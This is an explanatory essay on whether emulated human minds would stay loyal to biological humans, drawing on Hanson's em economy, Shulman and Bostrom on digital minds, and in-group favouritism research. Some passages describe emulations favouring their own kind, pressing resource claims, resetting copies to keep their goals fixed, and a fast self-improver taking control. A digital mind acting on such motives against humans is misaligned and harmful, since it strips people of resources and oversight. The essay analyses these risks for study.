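# Would Emulated Minds Be Loyal to Biological Humans? Self-Interest, Group Identity and Conflict

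## What emulated minds are and what they would inherit

A whole brain emulation, also called an "upload" or "em", is a working software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and behaves as that person would. The idea has a long history in science fiction, and it became something like a research programme in 2008, when Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute published a technical roadmap. Nobody has emulated a human brain yet. If someone does, the copy will presumably inherit the original person's wish to stay alive, appetite for status and preference for their own group, and computers might eventually run a great many such copies. They may stay loyal to biological humans, or they may come to see their own kind as "us" and biological humans as "them".

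Making an emulation means scanning a brain, building a model from the scan and running the model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how each step works at present. Scanning in enough detail destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically after death, cut it into slices that are often only tens of nanometres thick, and image every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces each neuron (nerve cell) from slice to slice and identifies the synapses, the junctions where neurons signal to one another, and human proofreaders correct the errors. The wiring map does not show how strongly each synapse acts or how readily each neuron fires. Modellers take those values from recordings of living brains where they exist and otherwise infer them from structure. A computer then runs the network, while a robotic or simulated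 body provides sights and sounds and carries out movements. The original is the person whose brain was scanned.

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish emulation from simulation, following Sandberg and Bostrom. A simulation matches what a system does by any means, while an emulation does so by reproducing the system's internal causes at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it is missing. The "digital twin" of the human brain that Stanford announced in November 2026 is a simulation by this definition. The team plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative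 aims to build digital twin of human* (2026).

The difference matters a good deal for loyalty. The diary model might write warmly about the diarist's family, but an emulation would have whatever produced the warmth, along with the grudges, fears and ambitions that the diarist didn't write down. This holds only for a faithful copy, and nobody knows yet how much biology a faithful copy needs. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how whole circuits behave) among the things that may be necessary. An emulation that left some of them out could have its original's memories but a different temperament.

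### What software allows that a body does not

A running emulation is a program with data, so whoever controls the hardware can do to it most of what people do to files. The economist Robin Hanson gives the fullest account of the consequences in *The Age of Em* (2016). He describes a new copy as having exactly the memories and mental habits of the emulation it came from. The two then diverge as their experiences differ. All the emulations of the same person make up a clan. An employer could train one emulation for a job and then copy it a million times.

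A saved state is a snapshot of an emulation from which new copies can start. Hanson reckons that emulations could afford to store one at least every five minutes of their own time. Saved states could insure against accidents, but Jeff Kaufman (2013), in *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, argues that they also change what a mind is useful for. Suppose an employer saves someone at a moment of peak creativity. The employer can then give that same fresh mind a new problem as often as needed. It can also assure some copies that a doubtful claim is true and others that it is false, so that each works out the consequences without the burden of uncertainty. It could even run a randomised trial in which the treatment and control groups are copies of the same person. Kaufman traces most of these ideas to a 2010 paper by Carl Shulman.

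Saved states also give whoever holds them power over an emulation, because it can be reset to an earlier snapshot if its outlook begins to shift. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon mentions resetting first as a trick that emulations might use on themselves to stay productive, and then as something "Big Brother" might use to keep their goals from changing.

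Hanson expects deletion to be routine. He predicts that "spurs", copies that start up for a task, run for a few hours and then end or retire, would do most of the work. He thinks emulations would see the end of a spur less as a death than as choosing not to remember a part of themselves. This is a guess about psychology, and no emulation exists yet to test it on.

Speed may be the strangest of these differences. Software runs faster on faster hardware, and an emulation's speed-up is how many times faster it runs than a biological human. The time an emulation experiences, called subjective time, is calendar time multiplied by the speed-up. At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation experiences about 2.7 years in one calendar day and completes a thirty-year career in eleven days. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, from about a millionth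 of human speed to a million times human speed. If so, an hour of subjective time costs about the same at any speed in that range, and an employer could get a year's thought within a day for about what it would cost at human speed.

### The state of the science in late 2026

Researchers have so far mapped whole brains only in small animals. The largest map, which Januszewski and Jain (2026) presented in September in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience*, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, with more than 166,000 neurons. A human brain has some 86 billion. The largest piece of human brain that anyone has imaged finely enough to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex. Simulations have grown much larger than maps. In 2025 a team ran a detailed model of a whole mouse cortex with almost ten million neurons, according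 to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, have since simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on a Chinese supercomputer. Their model is the size of a human brain, but it does not copy any particular person's, because they derived the wiring from magnetic resonance imaging, which cannot pick out single synapses. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems said it had "uploaded" a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model of over 125,000 neurons connected to a virtual body. Two weeks later, other researchers showed that a network based on a worm's wiring can also drive a virtual fly body, according to The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, so lifelike movement is poor evidence that anyone has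 copied a fly. Zanichelli and colleagues put mouse and human work at the proof-of-concept stage, and the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is "likely a few decades" away.

### Hanson's scenario

Most arguments about how emulations would treat biological humans are based on Hanson's picture of the world they would share. Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap, that people can copy them and run them at different speeds, and that nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a few tweaks. He also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. He then uses textbook economics and other standard science to work out what such a world would look like.

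The most important result is a fall in wages. Today a shortage of good engineers raises their pay for years, because new engineers take decades to grow up and train. With emulations, anyone who sees a wage above the cost of the hardware can rent more hardware and start another copy, and people will keep doing so until wages fall nearly to that cost. Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of running an emulation by the time about 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs. The emulations would be poor in that they would have little left after paying for their own existence, but they need not suffer hunger, sickness or physical pain.

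The same competition narrows the range of people who get copied. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson says that most emulations would be copies of the best few hundred humans; according to the summary of the book, most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Either way, nearly all emulations would descend from a tiny, unrepresentative sample of humans. Hanson compares its members to billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists, and expects them to be unusually hard-working, smart, conscientious and religious. Emulations would inherit their traits from these few people, so evidence about the average person may be a poor guide to them.

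Emulated minds would typically run about 1,000 times as fast as biological human minds. At that speed they would notice delays that biological humans do not, so two emulations would need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. They would therefore crowd into a few very dense, hot cities of computing hardware and leave the rest of the Earth to biological humans, at least for a while. The economy might double every few weeks.

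Biological humans could not compete for work at these wages and would all have to retire. They would live on capital, such as shares and land, and their total wealth would grow fast even as their share of the world's wealth shrank. Anyone with no assets or insurance when the change came would be in trouble, so Hanson advises people to acquire some beforehand. He likens biological humans in this world to today's retirees, whom others rarely kill or rob, and expects emulations to be grateful to biological humans but not to respect them much.

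This era might last only a calendar year or two before something else replaced it, and Hanson does not claim to know what. In that time, emulations running at the typical speed-up would experience one or two thousand years, about as long as separates the present from the Middle Ages or the Roman Empire, while biological humans would experience only the year or two.

Some of these figures are much less certain than others. The fall in wages follows fairly directly from cheap copying and free markets, though it would not happen if governments managed to restrict copying. Hanson extrapolates the length of the era from a pattern in just three earlier ones (foraging, farming and industry), which is very little evidence. He also assumed that other kinds of AI would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrived, so emulated workers would be in high demand. That order of events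 now looks unlikely, because many people had moved their forecasts for human-level AI earlier by the time of the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), and human emulation is probably still decades off. If other AI already does most of the work when the first emulations start up, there may be far fewer emulations, and they may have less power.

### "Us", "them" and two opening positions

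Psychologists call the people someone counts as "us" their in-group and the people they count as "them" an out-group. In-group favouritism means treating members of one's own group better than others, with or without hostility to outsiders. For example, a manager might give every good job to people from her home town while wishing everyone else well. In a world like Hanson's, emulations would do nearly all the work and could end up making most of the rules, so biological humans could lose a lot from this favouritism even if nobody hated them.

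Emulations would not necessarily choose their loyalties according to who is biological and who is emulated. An emulated nurse from Brazil might feel closest to other emulations, to Brazilians (emulated or biological), to nurses, to her living children or to her own copies. The person she was copied from had several loyalties at once, and she would start with the same ones.

Salamon's talk on the danger of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a person's, gives a short version of the hopeful view. She argues that a powerful system would rearrange the world to suit its goals, and that most large rearrangements would kill people. Because the range of possible goals is enormous, she compares designing a system that would keep humans around to threading a needle. Emulations are attractive because nobody has to design their goals, and they are a relatively known quantity: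 "They have our values." She adds that they "maybe" care about your arrangement of atoms, then immediately says that this has downsides too, while showing a picture of marching soldiers. She is comparing emulations with AI whose values might be alien, and she concludes only that humanity's chances are probably better with emulation than without it. The Foresight Institute's workshop report omits this warning and describes emulation as a possible route to software that is "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains", where "aligned" means roughly that the software wants what is good for people.

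Roger Dearnaley disputes that inference, without naming Salamon, in *3. Uploading*, an essay from a series on AI and ethics. He agrees that an upload would have all of a human's desires and drives, but he thinks having human desires is very different from caring about other people's. Two people who each want to survive, or to be in charge, have the same desire and may be enemies because of it. Dearnaley points out that Stalin had human values but was not well aligned with the citizens he ruled, and that nobody would have invented locks or police if people were aligned with one another. He grants that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, which makes them much safer than a machine with an arbitrary goal. But he says real devotion to another person's good is rare enough to have its own name, love, and he thinks even good parents are less selfless than he would want a mind with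 superhuman powers to be.

Laws and courts more or less keep people of ordinary ability in check, but Dearnaley doubts that they would restrain minds that can copy themselves, run faster and perhaps improve their own intelligence. He would trust uploads with such powers only under the supervision of a well-aligned AI that is smarter than they are. This reverses the hopeful view, since he wants aligned AI first to make uploading safe. He thinks uploads would be no more aligned with each other than with biological humans, so his argument does not predict a conflict with all uploads on one side and biological humans on the other. He expects most uploads to lose out too if the fastest self-improver takes control.

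## Self-interest, status and the value placed on others

Dearnaley's point that people with the same desire can be enemies applies to values that refer to whoever holds them, which philosophers call indexical. Ana and Ben may each want to survive, but Ana's wish for her own survival gives her no reason to save Ben. If she also wanted Ben to survive, they would share that goal. A faithful emulation would inherit both kinds of value from its original, those about itself and those about others. So Salamon's remark that emulations "have our values" could be true and still leave open how much any emulation cares about any particular biological human.

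Most people care a little about most others, but even people who care only about themselves can trade with one another. Trade helps Ben only while he has something Ana wants, though. If Ana cared about Ben, she would help him even if he had nothing to offer.

### The weight on another person's good

A simple way to write down this partial concern is:

value of an option = own payoff + *w* × the other person's payoff

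Here *w* is the weight someone puts on the other person's good. A weight of 1 means counting the other person's gains and losses as much as one's own, and 0 means indifference. A negative weight means wanting the other person to lose, which is roughly hatred.

Suppose an emulated engineer puts a weight of 0.1 on the welfare of a biological stranger. A new electricity tariff would gain her $10,000 and cost him $40,000. She values the tariff at 10,000 − 0.1 × 40,000 = $6,000, so she votes for it, although it would cost the two of them $30,000 overall. She cares about him enough to pay up to $4,000 to prevent an accident that would cost him $40,000. But she would accept any loss to him that is less than ten times her own gain. She would need a weight above 0.25 to vote against this tariff.

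A biological voter who gave others the same weight and had the same stake would vote the same way. Emulations would differ in how often they could make such choices and how much they would gain. If the economy doubled every few weeks, as Hanson expects, emulations would forgo a great deal of growth by leaving land or electricity to biological humans.

### What people give away

Economists have studied generosity mainly with the dictator game, in which one person receives some money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Engel (2011), in *Dictator games*, combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments. People gave away about 28 per cent on average, and more than a third gave nothing. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) reanalysed the data and confirmed most of Engel's results, but found that people give clearly less when they can also take money from the other person.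 Emulations with political power would be in that position, since whoever sets taxes can take as well as give. People also seem to give partly because they are observed, since giving falls by about half when not even the experimenter can tell who gave what.

Anyone who followed the formula exactly, with a weight *w* below 1, would keep every dollar, because a dollar kept would always count for more than a dollar given. The share people give is therefore not the same as *w*. Partial gifts suggest that people also care about fair shares or appearances, or that an extra dollar matters less to them the more they have.

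Research on social discounting, the fall of generosity with social distance, comes closer to measuring the weight. In the usual task, participants imagine a list of the 100 people closest to them. They then choose, for example, between $65 for themselves and $75 for person number 20. Someone who would keep $75 but gives up $65 has a switching point of about $70, which implies a weight of about 0.93 (70 divided by 75). Jones and Rachlin (2006), in *Social Discounting*, found that the amount people would forgo falls with distance along a hyperbola:

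*v* = *V* / (1 + *kD*)

where *D* is the recipient's social distance, *V* is the amount someone would forgo at zero distance and *k* sets how fast generosity falls. If *k* were 0.1, person number 10 would get half of *V* and person number 100 would get one eleventh. The curve is steep among friends and nearly flat among strangers.

Many of these studies used hypothetical choices, but the pattern also appears with real money. Liu, Derrington and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-cultural study of kinship premium and social discounting of generosity*, had 51 Chinese and 51 French students share sums of 80 to 120 euros (or the same number of yuan) with people they knew or, at distances 50 and 100, with anonymous recipients whose share went to a charity. The experimenters picked one decision at random and paid out a tenth of it. Chinese students gave 84 per cent to the person closest to them and French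 students gave 67 per cent. At distance 10 both groups gave 43 per cent, and at distance 100 they gave 7 and 8 per cent. Relatives got more than closeness alone would predict, though the extra amount shrank with distance.

However, nearly all the evidence comes from a narrow group of people. Tiokhin, Hackman and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizability is not optional*, reviewed 43 groups of participants from comparable studies and found that 40 consisted of Americans, university students or both. They then adapted the task for 200 villagers in Bangladesh and 44 in Indonesia, and also ran it with 40 American students. The Americans gave more to people they felt closer to, but the villagers did not. In both Bangladesh and Indonesia, villagers gave less to recipients who were less needy than themselves. The main comparison covered only the 20 people each participant felt closest to, so it doesn't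 show that villagers treat strangers like friends.

Neither pattern is encouraging for biological humans. Hanson expects emulations to descend from a small elite, who probably resemble the students more than the villagers. The emulations would start with their originals' friends and relatives near the top of the list, but almost all of the world's biological humans would rank past number 100, where strangers rank now. If emulations gave according to need, they might not give much either, because in Hanson's scenario they have little left after paying for their own existence, while many biological humans live on their investments.

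Emulations might not become more generous with age. An emulation could live for centuries of subjective time, and earlier studies in Asia had found older people more generous to distant others. But *Age Differences in Social Discounting and Charitable Giving in a U.S. Sample* (Lu and Löckenhoff, 2025) found no such difference among 432 Americans aged 18 to 93, and nobody has data on people who have lived for centuries.

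The stakes in laboratory experiments are another problem. Locey, Jones and Rachlin (2011), in *Real and hypothetical rewards in self-control and social discounting*, point out that large laboratory rewards are almost always hypothetical. How people divide 100 euros is weak evidence about what they would do if their own existence depended on the choice, as it sometimes would for emulations.

### Survival and status as software

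A biological person who loses a job may become poor but stays alive, whereas an emulation that can't pay for its hardware stops running, though someone may keep a saved state. An emulation on rented hardware would therefore have a vital interest in the price of electricity and computing. If the engineer in the tariff example needed the $10,000 to keep running for the next year, she would have to care far more about the stranger before she voted against the tariff.

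Competition would add to the danger. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a finished copy of the newest version, whereas a new human takes nine months to produce and starts out as a baby. They expect economic pressure to make owners erase "obsolete" minds very often. Many digital minds would then be psychologically mature and able to live for a very long time, but would have short life expectancies without a subsidy. This would give them a strong claim to resources and a strong motive to press it.

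Emulations would also have more to fear from attackers than humans do. An invader who massacres a human population destroys the country's production along with it. But Bostrom and Shulman note in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that a conqueror could hack or replace a population of digital minds, leave the hardware intact and keep the production.

How strongly all this would affect an emulation depends on what it regards as its own survival. Bostrom and Shulman think a person can survive being emulated, much like waking from a coma, and that an emulation can survive being moved to another computer. An emulation that agreed might not mind losing a particular machine if it could resume elsewhere. One that identified with the process running now would have as much to lose from a shutdown as a biological human has from death. People already disagree about this, and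 their emulations would start out with the same disagreements.

Status seeking would also survive uploading. Shulman and Bostrom observe that pleasure from relative status or from power over others is scarce however rich everyone gets, so wealth wouldn't satisfy it. In *3. Uploading*, Dearnaley firmly rejects the idea that an uploaded would-be dictator might settle for a virtual palace with virtual servants. Dictators who already have a palace rarely retire. People also want security, the admiration of their near-peers and the ability to make others behave as they think right, and a private virtual world supplies none of these.

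An emulation's near-peers (its colleagues, rivals, bosses and partners) would soon be mostly other emulations. Kindness to biological humans would then improve its reputation only if other emulations admired such kindness. They might admire it as people now admire philanthropy, in which case status seeking would protect biological humans, or they might come to see it as sentimental waste. Hiding people's choices cuts their giving by about half, so emulations' generosity to biological humans could depend a good deal on which attitude became common.

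### Which motives would multiply

The motives of the first emulations may matter less than those of the emulations that employers copy most. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) discusses a 1994 essay in which Hanson predicts that falling wages would select for capable people who will work for little and "who value life even when life is hard". He expects that the values of the few initial uploads with the most extreme attitudes would soon become the most common.

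The values of an emulated workforce can shift without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 1,000 scanned people are equally good at a job, but 990 of them would rather not exist than work almost all the time for no more than their upkeep. The other ten are willing, so employers fill every vacancy with copies of them. The workforce might number a billion but have the values of only ten people. A shift like this would take many generations among biological humans, but among emulations it takes only as long as the copying.

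James Hughes, a bioethicist, objected that this amounted to radical social Darwinism, because it would weed out the uploads who might want unions or a minimum wage. He called for redistribution, such as a basic income, and for regulation to slow the transition. Hanson replied that he was forecasting and had not recommended any of it. He also argued that keeping wages far above the cost of an upload would require preventing the vast majority of uploads from existing, through population controls much harsher than China's at the time.

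Hanson suggested taxing uploads to support those who lose out, but he noted that, if each copy counts as a person, this would tax the poor to support the relatively rich. An emulation with ordinary ideas about fairness might resent paying it.

The effect of competition on concern for biological humans is less clear. Competition would probably reduce expensive forms of generosity. A clan whose members send a tenth of their pay to biological relatives needs higher wages than one whose members send nothing, so it will tend to lose the work when wages are close to upkeep. But employers might also select for obedience. Bostrom and Shulman worry that, given market demand for compliance, one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into "an enormous exploited underclass". Those emulations might never rebel, even though they would have plenty to resent. Bostrom and Shulman also expect unregulated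 evolution to override the values of existing governments and voters with whatever reproduces best in the very short run, which could be bad for both biological humans and emulations.

### Unselfish reasons to put biological humans second

Most of the danger discussed so far comes from emulations caring too little about biological humans, but there would still be danger if they cared about everyone equally. In the formula above, an emulation that gave everyone a weight of 1 would favour whoever could benefit most, and that might rarely be a biological human.

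Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds going for a year, which adds up to 120 months of life instead of one. If the lives are about equally good, an impartial judge who has to choose will give the energy to the digital minds. From a simple utilitarian perspective, they say, people ought to hand over everything to super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it stops being useful. They don't endorse this conclusion and suggest a compromise instead.

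"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" lists nine ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries, but several would not apply to emulations. A faithful copy of a human brain would not feel pleasures beyond the human range, for example, or have preferences that are very easy to satisfy. But it could live cheaply, without food, housing or medicine, and multiply quickly. On Hanson's cost estimate, running faster would not make a subjective year any cheaper, but it would let a single emulation benefit from far more resources in a calendar year than any biological human could.

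Non-utilitarian societies can face this problem too. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to everyone. If digital minds can multiply and each has the same right to the payment, it has to shrink until biological humans can't live on it. Giving the money to whoever would benefit most wouldn't help humans either, because it would buy a year of life for a digital mind rather than one more day for a human.

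A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that this argument conflates two ways digital minds' claims could outweigh those of humans. A super-beneficiary is defined by how efficient one individual is, but the first reason listed is that digital minds would be numerous. A million minds might together have a large claim even if none of them has a stronger claim than a human. Someone who denies that separate people's claims add up in this way can resist the argument from numbers. The objection has less force against the argument that digital minds could live on few resources, since the energy in the example could instead give one emulation ten years of life.

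Ordinary people seldom follow such reasoning very far. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) reviews three recent books on similar questions, including whether the interests of insects might together outweigh those of humans. Hardly anyone has given farmland over to insects because of such arguments. Shulman and Bostrom note that states spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners who would benefit more. Emulations of ordinary people would probably be just as unwilling to sacrifice biological humans for efficiency. But people hold back partly because they put their own families and communities first. If an emulation's community consisted mostly of other emulations, that habit would be a further reason for it to put biological humans second.

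### Reasons to look after biological humans anyway

Emulations with human values would also have the usual human reasons for looking after people who cost more than they contribute. One is ancestry. People spend a great deal on ageing parents and grandparents without asking whether the money would do more good elsewhere, and emulations would at first have living relatives. Another is respect for their creators, including a sense that it is wrong to abandon people who once helped you and can no longer do anything in return. That respect would depend on whether biological humans had treated them well.

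Emulations might also want to preserve biological humans, as people want to preserve rare animals and old institutions. Shulman and Bostrom mention the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family as minorities that most people think it acceptable to protect at some expense. But someone can want to preserve a species without caring about each member of it. An emulation that valued humanity as a conservationist values rhinos might be content if only a few thousand humans survived.

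Abundance would reduce what emulations had to give up to treat humans well. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 per cent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. To a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99 per cent as good as the best option. By ordinary human standards, it might also be at least 90 per cent as good as humans getting everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. Emulations wouldn't need to be very generous to accept the split. An emulation that gave a human's welfare only 0.01 of the weight it gave its own would still have reason to help if the human gained more than a hundred times what the emulation lost.

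But many people can be poor even in a rich world. Shulman and Bostrom warn that if digital minds multiply until resources run short, their claims to support become "effectively insatiable". An economy that kept copying workers until wages only covered upkeep might produce thousands of times what today's does, but the typical emulation would still have almost nothing to spare for anyone else.

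## How people form groups, and whether emulations would be one

How much people care about a stranger depends partly on whether they count the stranger as one of "us". But most groups people belong to have little effect on whom they count as "us". Left-handed people, for example, don't band together, and emulations might not either.

### Social identity theory

In *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, Tajfel and Turner (1979) explain group loyalty in three steps. First, people categorize themselves and others, for example as Catholics and Protestants, to make sense of the social world. Second, they identify with a category, coming to see it as part of who they are and drawing some self-esteem from it. Outsiders' labels don't produce this identification by themselves, though they can in the long run. Third, people compare their group with others. A group's standing is always relative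 to other groups, so people who want to think well of themselves look for ways in which their group is better than a relevant rival.

Tajfel and Turner meant social identity theory to supplement realistic conflict theory, an older view that groups become hostile when they want the same scarce things. They agreed that this happens, but they thought groups could also compete because they compare themselves with each other, even with nothing material at stake.

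They also thought it matters whether people believe they can leave their group. When people think talent or luck could get them into a better group, they tend to act as individuals. When leaving seems impossible, as in a caste system, they tend to act as members of their group and treat members of the other group as all alike. A biological human could become an emulation by paying for a scan, but an emulation could not go back to its old body. An emulation that disliked its position would therefore have more reason than most people to try to improve the position of emulations in general.

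### The minimal group experiments

The theory grew out of a surprising result in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour* (1971), in which Tajfel and three colleagues looked for the minimum conditions that would make people discriminate. According to Otten (2016), in *The Minimal Group Paradigm and its maximal impact*, they planned to start with meaningless groups and add features until discrimination appeared, but people discriminated even when the groups were meaningless.

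The experimenters asked 14- and 15-year-olds to guess how many dots were on a screen, or to choose between paintings by Klee and Kandinsky. They then told each participant privately which group he was in, supposedly based on his answers but actually chosen at random. Nobody knew who else was in either group. Each participant then divided money between two other people by picking one column from a table. He knew only their code numbers and groups, and he could not give himself anything.

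Blank (2003), in *Identifying Dominant Allocation Strategies of Individuals in the Minimal Group Paradigm*, explains a well-known table with 13 columns. Five of them show how it works:

| | 1st | 4th | 7th | 10th | 13th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member of own group gets | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Member of other group gets | 1 | 7 | 13 | 19 | 25 |
| Own group's lead | 6 | 3 | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Total | 8 | 17 | 26 | 35 | 44 |

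The last column gives both recipients the most points they can get. The first gives the participant's own group 12 fewer points and the other group 24 fewer, and its only benefit is that the participant's group comes out ahead. Yet in the 1971 experiments, the combined total had no significant effect on choices. The own group's profit had some effect, and the wish to come out ahead had the clearest effect.

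The weight *w* measures how much someone values another person's good. Each step to the left takes one point from the participant's own group and two from the other group. If he values his own group's points at 1 each, a step is worth taking only if he gives the other group's points a weight below −0.5. That looks like hatred, but it is hard to believe that anyone hates strangers because they like Kandinsky's paintings. Tajfel and Turner argue that participants wanted their group to win and could compare the groups only by money.

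Most participants may not have wanted a lead very much. The average can be the same whether everyone is slightly competitive or a few people are very competitive, so Blank looked at 32 people individually in his own experiment. About half mainly aimed for equal shares, and only seven mainly aimed for the biggest lead. If emulations were similar, perhaps one in five would give something up to stay ahead of biological humans. That minority could still matter a lot if employers copied those emulations most.

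Psychologists still disagree about why people favour such empty groups. Some of Otten's sources suggest that participants expect members of their own group to favour them in return. Deschrijver and Ramsey (2025), in *Unequal resource division occurs in the absence of group division and identity*, question whether groups are needed. In seven experiments with more than 1,400 people, participants divided resources unequally when the other person merely resembled them or differed from them in some arbitrary way. The University of Sydney's *Discrimination can arise from individual, random differences* (2025) attributes this to the negative emotions that noticing a difference often brings. If so, emulations might treat biological humans a little worse simply for being different, before anybody had thought of emulations as a people.

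Emulations would also meet two conditions that strengthen the effect. *Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2017 review of four decades of experiments, which found more discrimination when participants thought they had chosen their group or would share its fate. Emulations whose originals volunteered for scanning would remember making that choice, and those in the same data centre would share a fate because they would all stop if its power failed.

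### How strong the favouritism is

*Ingroup Favoritism in Cooperation* (Balliet, Wu and De Dreu, 2014) combined 212 results from experiments in which people could give something up to help others. People helped members of their own group more than outsiders by 0.32 standard deviations, a small to medium difference. If you picked one decision about an insider and one about an outsider at random, the insider would be treated better roughly 59 times in 100. The gap was only 0.19 in games where the recipient had no say, such as the dictator game, but 0.42 where each person's result depended on what the other did. This suggests that people favour insiders partly because they expect something back.

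Newer studies have looked well beyond Western students. Romano, Sutter and colleagues (2021), in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world*, had 18,411 people play a game in which each player got 10 units and could pass any number of them to a partner. The experimenters doubled whatever was passed, so a pair earned the most in total if both players gave everything, but each player earned more by keeping everything. Participants gave 0.22 standard deviations more to partners from their own country than to foreigners or people of unknown nationality. The difference was significant in 39 of the 42 countries. It was about as large when choices were private as when they were public, and good government and the rule of law did not reduce it.

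Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup (2025), in *Cognitive processes of ingroup favoritism across 20 countries*, tested 1,850 people in newly invented groups and found favouritism in every country. The odds of a generous choice were 4.57 times as high when the recipient was an insider, so someone who was generous to outsiders 20 per cent of the time would be generous to insiders about 53 per cent of the time. This effect is much bigger than the one between nations, perhaps because participants had first competed against a member of the other group for a bonus. People who were more generous in general also discriminated more, so scanning only kind people might produce emulations that favour one another over biological humans.

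### Self-categorization and the meta-contrast ratio

*Rediscovering the Social Group* (1987), by John Turner and colleagues, tries to explain which group a person will identify with. According to its self-categorization theory, people can think of themselves as human beings, as members of a narrower group or as individuals, and they switch between these as the situation changes. A chemist may feel like a chemist among physicists and like a scientist among politicians. When people think of themselves as members of a group, they see themselves and the other members as more or less interchangeable.

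Turner's theory predicts that people will use the division that best separates those who are alike from those who are different. The meta-contrast ratio measures this:

meta-contrast ratio = average difference between members and non-members / average difference among members

The higher the ratio, the more a set of people looks like a group. Take the emulated nurse from Brazil, and suppose she rates how different other people seem from her on a scale from 0 to 10. These numbers are invented:

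| People she compares herself with | Emulations few and new | Emulations many and adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian emulations | 2 | 2 |
| Foreign emulations | 5 | 3 |
| Brazilian biological humans | 3 | 8 |
| Foreign biological humans | 6 | 9 |

In the early period she runs at about human speed, works with biological colleagues and remembers having a body last year. For simplicity, this calculation gives the four kinds of people equal weight and uses only differences from her. If she divides people into emulations and biological humans, the average difference from the other side is (3 + 6)/2 = 4.5 and the average difference from her own side is (2 + 5)/2 = 3.5, a ratio of about 1.3. If she divides them into Brazilians and foreigners, the ratio is 5.5/2.5 = 2.2. Because the second ratio is higher, she will mostly think of herself as a Brazilian.

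In the later period, emulations run 1,000 times faster than biological humans, live in their own cities and share customs that biological humans hardly know. The ratio for emulations against biological humans is now 8.5/2.5 = 3.4, while the ratio for Brazilians against foreigners has fallen to 6/5 = 1.2. The ratios changed because her life became more like the lives of foreign emulations and less like those of biological Brazilians, and this didn't require a quarrel with anyone.

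But suppose she has many copies and differs from them by only 1 on average. Everyone else differs from her by about 5.5, so the ratio for her clan is 5.5, higher than for either of the other divisions. By this measure, clans would look more like groups than emulations as a whole would.

The ratio alone can't predict which group a person will identify with, since it is nearly always highest for small groups of very similar people. Turner and his colleagues added that a category must make sense of how people are actually behaving, and that the person must be ready to use it because of past habits or present goals. The nurse has decades of practice at thinking of herself as Brazilian, but a vote on taxing emulations could make her feel like an emulation for a week, even in the early period.

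### What turns favouritism into hostility

In *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999), Marilynn Brewer argued that attachment to one's own group does not require hostility to others and that much discrimination consists of not helping outsiders. The results of Balliet and colleagues and of Romano and colleagues fit this view. However, the game in the 42-nation study gave players no way to hurt anyone, so it was a poor test of hostility. Studies of penalties have had mixed results. Otten reports that meaningless groups no longer have a reliable effect when participants hand out punishments instead of rewards, but the review described by Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues found this in only some studies.

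Brewer thought that favouritism turns into hostility when people feel threatened, compete for resources or power, or believe that their group is morally superior. Politicians can also stir up hostility for their own purposes. The most famous evidence on competition comes from Robbers Cave, a summer camp in Oklahoma where Muzafer Sherif and colleagues studied 22 boys of about eleven in 1954. They split the boys into two groups, which named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles, and kept the groups apart for about a week. Then they announced a tournament with prizes only for the winning side, and within days the groups were burning each other's flags and raiding each other's cabins.

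Working together on a series of problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a failed water supply and a truck that wouldn't start, made the groups friendlier. Bringing them together for meals and films had not helped. Before the problems, fewer than a tenth of the friends the boys chose were from the other group. Afterwards, the figure was 36 per cent among the Rattlers and 23 per cent among the Eagles.

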